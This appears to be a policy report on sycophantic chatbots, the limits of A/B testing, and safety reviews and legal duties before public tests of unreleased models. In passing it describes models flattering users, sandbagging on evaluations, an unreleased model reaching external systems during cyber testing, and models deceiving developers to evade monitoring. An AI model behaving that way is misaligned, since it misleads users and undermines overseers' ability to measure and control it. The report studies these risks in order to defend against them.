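Later experiments have examined whether people prefer sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

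Participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. But those who had discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A company running the same comparison as an A/B test would have seen only the ratings and return visits, and launched the sycophantic version.

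These experiments had no neutral condition. The other chatbot disapproved of the user, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and then choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often cited objective advice.

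Users may not notice sycophancy while they are enjoying it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed the conversations because they felt validated. This suggests a developer could correct the selection of facts and keep some of the warmth. Sycophancy also affects practical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with novices solving problems, a less sycophantic chatbot corrected or weakened more of their wrong beliefs than a highly sycophantic one.

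Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from a live product, Anthropic's Claude, for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers measured the potential for harm, not actual harm. People who submit ratings may also be unusual, but OpenAI relied on the same kind of rating.

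Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people who had no chat, probably because the chatbot also supplied useful information and users allowed for its bias.

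When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The evidence that they were also less keen to use it again was weaker. These results are consistent with the others if people like some agreement but not unlimited agreement. The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a quarrel with a friend wants support more than someone forecasting share prices does. A product team therefore can't assume that users in an A/B test will prefer the more sycophantic variant or reject it, so it has to measure sycophancy separately.

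### Harms that take longer than the test

OpenAI did not say how long the April test ran or how many users it included. GG came out in late March and HH on 25 April, so a test comparing them cannot have lasted much more than four weeks, and was probably shorter. In its first explanation, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Some effects appear only with repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day. Those with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it over time. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory.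 But the participants spent no less time with other people, so even a complete record of their behaviour might not have revealed the problem, which the researchers found by asking about satisfaction.

Heavier use can be a bad sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, so this does not establish that heavy use harmed them, but a company still should not treat a rise in usage as evidence that its users are better off.

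Following people for longer is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) answered, and 108 of them no longer used chatbots. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing participants, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about why people dropped out. People who gave up chatbots after a bad experience may be the least likely to answer a survey about them.

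### Harms too rare for the sample

Suppose a company gives a variant to 100,000 users for a week and sees no serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Among the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time, that rate would mean 15,000 people seriously harmed each week. The real number could be anywhere from zero to that upper limit.

The calculation also assumes that staff would notice every case, which they would not have done in the spring of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. If staff notice only one case in ten, the upper limit rises tenfold, to 150,000 people a week.

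Many harms also occur in the control group, which makes a variant's contribution harder to detect. After August 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 70 people in a group of 100,000. If a variant raised the rate by a fifth, a test group of that size would have about 84, but chance alone often produces a gap of 14 between such groups. The company would need more than 600,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the variant really had this effect, a test that large would lead to roughly 86 additional people with such signs.

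A larger live test is therefore a poor way to look for rare, serious harms. It is better to look for them in safety checks before the public uses the model.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, and these cases should not be attributed to it. But they show that some of the harms at issue are too serious for a rise in daily visits to offset.

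### Better designs

The most direct improvement is to choose the harm measures, and a limit for each, before the test begins. Cheng and colleagues built one suitable set of prompts from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each of these posts, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Across 11 models, the AI sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A team can run such prompts on every candidate and on the current version. It should set an absolute limit as well as one relative to the current version, which may already be too sycophantic.

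Users can help detect sycophancy if the company asks them something more specific than whether they liked the answer. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated a chatbot on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They easily distinguished chatbots built to be high in sycophancy from those built to be low in it, and the overall scores differed by more than two standard deviations. Subtler flattery would be harder to spot, so the ratings should supplement the fixed prompts.

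For a harm measure, the team should set the largest increase it will tolerate and require the whole confidence interval to lie below that limit. "No significant increase" is the wrong standard, because a small enough test will nearly always meet it. Suppose the limit is a rise of two percentage points in uncritical agreement. A measured rise of 0.5 points, give or take 1, passes. If the margin is 3 points instead, the interval extends to 3.5, so the result fails and the team has to collect more data.

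To detect harms that develop slowly, a company can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for some months after launch and survey both groups about their well-being and relationships. However, the group on the old version misses real improvements, and later updates complicate the comparison. The company should also try to survey people who stop using the product, since they disappear from its usage data.

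Expert testers need the authority to stop a launch even when the metrics are good. Because experts have their own tastes and may block something users rightly like, a veto works better if it pauses the launch while the team finds a way to measure the concern. Public test sets for sycophancy already existed in April 2025, so OpenAI could have used them to check its testers' concerns before launching HH.

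### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, publish the known limitations of each update, and in some cases add an "alpha" phase for volunteers to try a model early.

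Outsiders could not easily check these promises. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An October update made it better at recognising and calming users in distress. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI also began to search conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, prompt users to take breaks, and alert parents if a child indicated plans for self-harm.

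Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

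## Safety checks before the public meets a model

Developers usually organise their safety work around a launch. They test the model for dangerous abilities, then release it with a system card describing its capabilities, safety tests and known limits. An anonymized public test often happens weeks before the launch, when some of that work may be unfinished. A pre-exposure review brings the essential checks forward, so a checkpoint must pass them before the public can use it.

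Leaving the law aside, whether a company must run safety checks before the public uses a model depends on the wording of its own safety framework. This is a published policy on how the company tests models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and how it responds to the results.

### What triggers an evaluation

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The triggers in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google policies do not mention arenas or stealth listings, so a test team has to work out whether the general wording covers them.

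Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest trigger for safety checks. Staff assess a new frontier model's critical capabilities before its first external deployment, and Google counts any release to people or organisations outside the company as external. An arena entry, a stealth listing and even a small A/B test in the Gemini app all qualify.

Google may skip the assessment only for a small, private release to particular outsiders, such as a few trusted testers, and only if the responsible internal body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a dangerous capability level. A test of 1,000 votes could arguably count as small, but it is not private, because anyone with a browser can take part.

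Google's rules are looser for later versions of a model. It treats checkpoints as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs a new full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The first checkpoint of a new generation to enter an arena therefore needs the full assessment, while a later variant, or a retuned version of a launched model in an A/B test, may need only a short comparison with its predecessor.

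OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Its examples include every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally. The framework doesn't define external deployment, but on an ordinary reading, a model the public is using has been deployed. Someone could argue that OpenAI does not yet plan to deploy a variant it is only testing. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides ambiguous cases, so the team running the test should ask it.

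OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, also commits it to evaluations before deployment but allows lighter ones for updated models. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, as of May 2025 the company ran safety checks on a candidate model before A/B testing it with a small number of users. These rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

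Anthropic's wording is the hardest to apply, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) refers to "publicly deployed" models without defining the term. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models in public deployment on a chosen date. A model that spent two weeks on a stealth listing between two of those dates might never appear in a report. Anthropic would have to produce a separate analysis only if it considered the test a public deployment and the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant deployment decisions, but outsiders would not necessarily learn of them.

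Anyone judging a test by Meta or xAI should also check whether the company's policy makes the duty to evaluate start when outsiders first use a model or only at general release.

Even full compliance with these frameworks leaves much untested, because they concern catastrophes. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A chatbot that praises one user for stopping their medication falls far below both thresholds, so a review before public exposure has to cover more than these frameworks do.

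The platform Arena includes no safety check in its procedure for unreleased models. It does require a provider that wants a model on the public leaderboard shortly before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to launch. Arena could ask for a similar statement before any anonymous test, confirming that the provider has tested that checkpoint for dangerous capabilities and harmful answers. This would add little work for a careful provider, which would already have run those tests.

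### When exposure came first

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had. A company can prevent unapproved tests by configuring its servers not to send public traffic to a checkpoint until the reviewer has signed off.

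Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that it had carried out safety tests and would publish the card when the model became generally available. If it had done the tests, users were not necessarily less safe, but nobody outside the company could check. External deployment now triggers Google's capability assessments even when a release is called experimental, but that label can still delay public disclosure.

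In 2026, eWeek reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, not a public test. This appears to be the July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) said the incident showed that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

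If a model can act on other computers, a review just before the public test may come too late, because the model can put outsiders at risk as soon as the developer's own staff give it tools.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a different kind of failure. OpenAI did its safety checks before release, but they missed the model's sycophancy because no launch test covered it.

### A pre-exposure review in eight steps

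No company has published a procedure specifically for anonymized tests, so the one below adapts parts of the frameworks and fills the gaps with ordinary engineering practice. The order of the steps matters because a team cannot set sensible limits on a test until it knows what the model can do.

| Step | Evidence that suffices | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the exact checkpoint | The server that will answer the public runs the same files as the test reports describe | Reports give a model family and a date but no checkpoint |
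| Test for dangerous capabilities | Scores stay clear of the warning level with refusals removed and tools attached | Scores are low because the model refused or the testers used weak prompts |
| Test refusals and conduct with vulnerable users | Results fall within limits the team wrote down beforehand | Single answers look good, but answers deteriorate in long conversations |
| Attach production safeguards | Attacks sent through the platform's own connection set off the filters | Filters work in the company's app but not in the public test |
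| Limit tools, audience and volume | The server enforces every limit | Traffic passes the limit and continues |
| Name someone who can stop the test | That person has stopped it in a timed drill | They need a meeting first |
| Fix stopping rules | A dated document sets the thresholds | Staff argue about the threshold after the first incident |
| Log and report incidents | A staged complaint reaches the right person within hours | The team learns of a problem from the press |

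A model's name is too vague for a safety record because several variants may share it. The team should record a cryptographic hash of the model's files, which is a short code that changes if the files change at all. It should also record the system prompt, the tools and the version of each safety filter, because any of these can change the model's answers. Without these details, the team may not be able to reproduce an answer that someone complains about or tell which variant gave it.

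Developers test for dangerous capabilities to find the most that a determined attacker could get from a model. OpenAI therefore tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It runs automated tests first and sets a score for each in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment.

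A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. Reviewing its first year under its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A model may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Under OpenAI's framework, a team that suspects this should use a method that overcomes it or make a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, which is a sensible default before a public test.

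**Refusals and conduct.** The team now has to test the model as users will meet it, with its refusals intact. The tests need to include requests the model should refuse, harmless requests that resemble them, and conversations with people who are suicidal, delusional or very young. By the rule of three, if the model gives no harmful answers to 300 different disallowed requests, its rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is probably below about 1%. Running the same 30 requests ten times each would be much weaker evidence, though some repetition is useful because in Arena's December tests, models often complied on a later attempt.

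Company frameworks give little help with vulnerable users. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it says in its Frontier Governance Framework that monitoring after deployment may deal with harmful manipulation better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for a covert political campaign, which is visible only across many accounts. But it is a poor argument for not testing how a model responds to a person in crisis, because testers can write those conversations in advance. The test conversations should be long, since GPT-5 had trouble recognising harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

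In 2024 Anthropic described a plan for four layers of protection: controls on who has access, filters that check prompts and answers as the model writes, slower monitoring that examines conversations more closely, and a rapid response when someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). An anonymized test weakens some of these layers. An arena admits everyone, so the provider can't limit access to users it trusts. The provider may also see all the traffic as coming from a single customer, the platform, which makes it harder to spot or ban one person making repeated attempts.

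Safety therefore depends more on the model's own refusals and the live filters. The provider should attack both through the same connection that the public will use. Engineers often give internal testers an endpoint with fewer filters, and they could easily give the platform that endpoint by mistake.

An agent with a browser can carry out bad advice that a text-only model could only give. The team should remove every tool the test does not need and restrict the rest, for instance by letting the agent edit files in a temporary workspace but not send email.

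The more conversations a test includes, the more often a known weakness will cause harm. Arena picked about four unacceptable requests per thousand conversations for its December tests. At that rate, a test with 10,000 conversations would include about 41 such requests. The best model in Arena's tests complied with 3.6% of these requests, so it would give one or two harmful answers. The worst complied with 44.2% and would give about 18. In an A/B test with a million users and five conversations each, the best model would give more than 700. The rate among ordinary app users may well be lower, since some arena visitors go there to try to break models, but the team can make the same calculation with its own figures.

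Most conversations on Arena end without a vote, so a limit on votes does not cap the public's exposure to a model. To cap it, the provider needs to count requests on its own server and close the connection when they reach the limit.

One named person should be able to end the test at any time without consulting anyone, because committees are bad at stopping tests outside working hours. That person should not be responsible for the launch date or the leaderboard score, and a deputy should cover their time off.

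The company also needs to know how long it takes to stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards from training to external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a mechanism that halts a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The full rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service. Stopping a small public test should take much closer to 35 seconds, since the provider can send all the test's traffic back to an existing model.

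Arena lets a provider withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Once a model is public, Arena won't pause or end an evaluation that has started, and it removes the model from the leaderboard if its programming interface does not stay available for at least 30 days. The provider can still cut off access itself, but it may lose a prominent ranking by doing so. It is therefore better to find faults before release, when the provider can withdraw the model without that risk.

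One confirmed case of the gravest harms should end the test. For more common faults, the team needs to set the number of cases that ends it, and can do so by working out how often each possible number would lead to the wrong decision. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers and the team can tolerate one bad answer per thousand. If that is the true rate, stopping at two bad answers would end the test needlessly 26% of the time, and stopping at four would do so 2% of the time. If the true rate were five per thousand, stopping at two would correctly end the test 96% of the time, compared with 73% for stopping at four.

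Stopping at two ends quite a few acceptable tests. For an anonymized test that is usually the right choice, because a false alarm delays the provider by a few days and nobody else depends on the model yet.

OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident through automated monitoring, employees, users' complaints, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how serious it is, contain it, look for the cause and decide whether they have to report it to an authority. But a person who receives a dangerous answer from a code-named model does not know which company to write to, so the complaint goes to the platform or to social media. The provider should agree with the platform in advance how quickly it will forward complaints, and ask it to include the model's label and the time of the conversation with each one. The provider should also keep its records after the test ends, since a user may report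 harm weeks after the code name has disappeared.

### When results from a sibling checkpoint will do

A company that tests ten variants often does not need to repeat every evaluation for each one. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one below its High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. (Distillation trains one model on another's outputs.) Google compares checkpoints at the end of a post-training run by origin, size and benchmark scores, and may repeat a light version of its dangerous-capability tests.

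Relying on an earlier checkpoint's results instead of testing a later one is sensible for capabilities if both come from the same base model, the later one has not had substantial extra training in a relevant skill, and the earlier result was well clear of the threshold. Old results don't cover new tools, however. A checkpoint that tested as harmless in a chat window may be capable of much more with a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. OpenAI's framework therefore covers significant new features as well as new models.

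Every variant needs its own refusal and conduct tests, because variants differ mostly in the last stages of training, which shape how a model refuses and behaves. A small adjustment that makes a model warmer may also make it less willing to contradict a user. A team also cannot approve several changes separately and assume the combination is safe, as OpenAI found when it combined individually promising changes in GPT-4o. These tests are mostly automated, so they take modest effort compared with a full expert investigation of bioweapons or hacking.

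### A minor change of tone

Suppose a company has retrained its released chat model to sound less formal and wants to try the new version on some of its users. The base model and tools are unchanged. If the team records the checkpoint, runs a few general and dangerous-capability benchmarks, and finds no change beyond the usual variation between runs, it can reuse the earlier capability results.

Most of the review concerns how the model behaves. A friendlier tone could easily bring more flattery, so the team runs its sycophancy prompts and its long conversations with distressed users on both the old and new versions. It compares the new version with fixed limits as well as with the old one, and asks experienced testers to spend time using it. If a tester says it feels wrong, the team finds out why before going further.

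The production filters are already in place, although the team should confirm that they cover the new version. A test on several thousand adults is enough to detect a large change in ratings or return visits. The on-call manager can return everyone to the old version immediately, and must do so under the written rules if, for example, reviewers find two answers that endorse a delusion. The review consists mostly of rerunning tests the company already has, so there is little excuse for skipping it.

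### An agent that can hack

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

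The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that either model could break into a well-defended company, or that a user could get past the released product's safeguards. But it is the right kind of evidence for a capability test, which measures what the model could do if its safeguards failed. It also supports OpenAI's earlier judgement in *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

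A team with a new, unreleased checkpoint of such an agent should assume that it has the same hacking ability as its sibling models, and can't use GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as evidence that it doesn't. A stealth listing would be a particularly bad way to try it out, because the platform would offer it free to people the provider can't identify, many of whom would connect it to their own tools. Removing the provider's tools would help less than usual, because a user can copy working attack code from the chat and run it elsewhere.

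A provider might argue that a competitor's model can already do the same. Google considers such comparisons when it judges how much risk a model adds. OpenAI sets stricter conditions: before lowering its safeguards for this reason, it would have to find that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Acknowledging the change publicly would be difficult while the model's existence is still secret.

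Early testing of this agent belongs in isolated networks and with a few vetted security firms under contract. Even there, the Hugging Face incident is a reason to monitor the agent and not rely on isolation alone. Entering the agent in an arena is defensible only when the safeguards planned for launch are complete and have held up under attack, and the people who would approve the launch have approved the test. By then the model is nearly ready for release, so an early score is less useful.

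### Is a small public test a safety measure in itself?

Some developers would object that laboratory tests miss faults, and that a careful company finds them by letting a limited number of people use a model before everyone else is exposed. There is a good deal of truth in this. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes in behaviour. Users had noticed within days of release a fault that the company's automated tests missed. Releasing a model to 10,000 people is also safer than releasing it to 500 million.

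That comparison, however, omits the option of reviewing the model first and then showing it to 10,000 people. The review lets developers fix the faults that can be found in a laboratory before they use the small test to look for the rest. Users gain nothing from discovering a fault that testing with an existing set of prompts would have revealed in an afternoon.

The rule of three also limits what staged exposure can show. Even if nobody in the first stage suffers a particular harm, a next stage ten times larger could still harm up to 30 people. A next stage only twice as large could harm up to six, whatever the size of the first stage. Irritating six people with a clumsy answer is acceptable if it exposes the problem, but six deaths are not, and no schedule of gradual expansion makes that number small enough. For harms that serious, the evidence has to come from tests that put no member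 of the public at risk.

The objection does justify releasing the model to progressively larger groups once the review is complete, starting with employees, then volunteers who know that they are trying an unfinished model, then a small share of ordinary users. OpenAI's plan for an opt-in alpha phase fits this pattern. Delay has drawbacks too, especially if the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the current one, and in that case the company may reasonably shorten the later stages. But hiding the model's name does not help anyone find faults. Volunteers who know whose model they are using can report a problem directly to the people who can fix it.

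## When the law treats a public test as a release

A company can decide whether a public test counts as a release under its own safety framework, but a regulator or court decides whether it counts under a statute. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are in force and impose duties on developers when they release a powerful model. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of the three laws mentions arenas, stealth listings or A/B tests, so a provider's lawyer has to work out whether testing a checkpoint on the public counts as "deploying" it or "placing it on the market".

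If the law treats a public test as a release, an anonymous test may not be possible. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report on its own website, which reveals that it has a new model in use somewhere.

### California: use or evaluation?

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who trains a frontier model, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A late variant can therefore exceed the threshold even if an early checkpoint did not. For example, a base run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations followed by 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning totals 1.01 × 10^26.

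The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The developer may redact trade secrets if it explains why. Redactions might hide the link to a particular code name, but the developer can't leave out the whole report.

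The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The codified version at Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the same wording. The statute does not define "primary purpose" or specify whether the developer's, the platform's or the user's purpose counts.

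An arena entry fits the exclusion best because the provider gives the checkpoint to a company whose business is comparing models. One can also argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the arena's visitors are third parties too, they came to get a question answered, and most of their conversations produce no vote. But if the provider withdraws the model once it has enough votes, there is a strong case that evaluation is the primary purpose.

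A stealth listing is harder to defend. Programmers connect the model to their own tools, which is very close to "combination with other software". They may also rely on it for real work for weeks. The provider's best reply is that it collects their prompts to improve the model, since the exclusion covers development as well as evaluation. Oddly, this gives a provider that trains on its users' material a better claim to the exclusion than one that doesn't.

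A company running an A/B test wants to evaluate the variant, but the test also looks like ordinary use, because the customer may be paying for the app and the company would have answered the same request with some model anyway. The question of whether a test counts as a release doesn't arise for many A/B tests, because the variant is not a "substantially modified version" of the released model. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a variant meets that description. A change of tone would rarely qualify, but a model from a new training run needs a report as soon as the company deploys it.

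There is a good argument for reading the exclusion narrowly. SB 53 refers elsewhere to third-party evaluators and to outsiders who assess catastrophic risk, so the legislature may well have been thinking of professional testers, who need access before a launch. But the exclusion isn't limited to professionals or to a maximum number of people. Still, if the developer's stated purpose were decisive, a company could call any free launch an evaluation, and the word "primary" would have very little effect. A court would probably look at what the company did: whether it wrote down a question, capped the number of users, used the results and ended the test on time. A decision rule written before the test is therefore useful legal evidence.

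Some duties apply whether or not the test counts as deployment. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, but arena tests are not designed for that. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

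### New York from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a test that ends before then creates no duty under it.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced that January, defines "deploy" as California does, including the exclusion for developing and evaluating, so the same arguments about the three channels apply. New York is stricter about incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred or having good reason to believe it did. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

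Even where the exclusion applies, the amendment says a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's financial regulator. A provider that shows its test is not a deployment may still be operating the model there. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but lists no individual models, so it would not expose a code name. A company whose test runs over the New Year should still have the statement ready.

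Neither Arena nor OpenRouter takes on these duties by hosting someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. California's definition also covers only those who train a model. The provider can't pass the duty to the platform by contract.

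### What the EU exempts

Article 2(8) of the AI Act has a broader exemption, which covers research, testing and development that happen before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which is a large exception. This wording is the same in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) and in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke that includes the changes that took effect in July.

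Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather robust data and verify that the system conforms with the Act. Such a trial does not count as placing the system on the market if it meets every condition in Article 57, which covers sandboxes supervised by a regulator, or in Article 60, which covers high-risk systems.

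An arena test takes place outside a laboratory and gathers data, but nobody runs one to verify conformity with the AI Act. A provider could therefore argue that its test falls outside the definition and keeps the exemption. This argument offers limited protection, because the exemption ends once the provider places the model on the market. Only a test that meets Article 57 or 60 comes with an assurance that this has not happened, and a provider that makes this argument gives up that assurance.

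High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. To test one on the public under Article 60, the provider must submit a plan to the national authority and wait for approval, which it can generally assume after 30 days without a reply. The provider must also register the test, protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and make sure that someone can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants can leave at any time and have their personal data deleted.

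Article 61 requires participants' informed consent before the test. The provider must tell them the aims of the test, how long they will take part, and how to contact it or its legal representative. A provider could technically use a code name, since it can give only the representative's details, but it could not run a secret A/B test. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. The extended testing rules were not delayed and have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

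A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so its provider can't use Article 60 to test it on the public before release, as a company testing recruitment software can. The chatbot's provider has no legal route for such a test unless a regulator admits it to a sandbox.

### When a general-purpose model is on the EU market

Under Article 3, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, including making a model available for the first time through a programming interface, a web chatbot or a mobile app. A stealth listing resembles the first example, and an arena entry resembles the second. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines,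 though they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a provider could argue that a checkpoint under test is a prototype. But this exclusion ends when a model is placed on the market, so it can't help decide when that happens.

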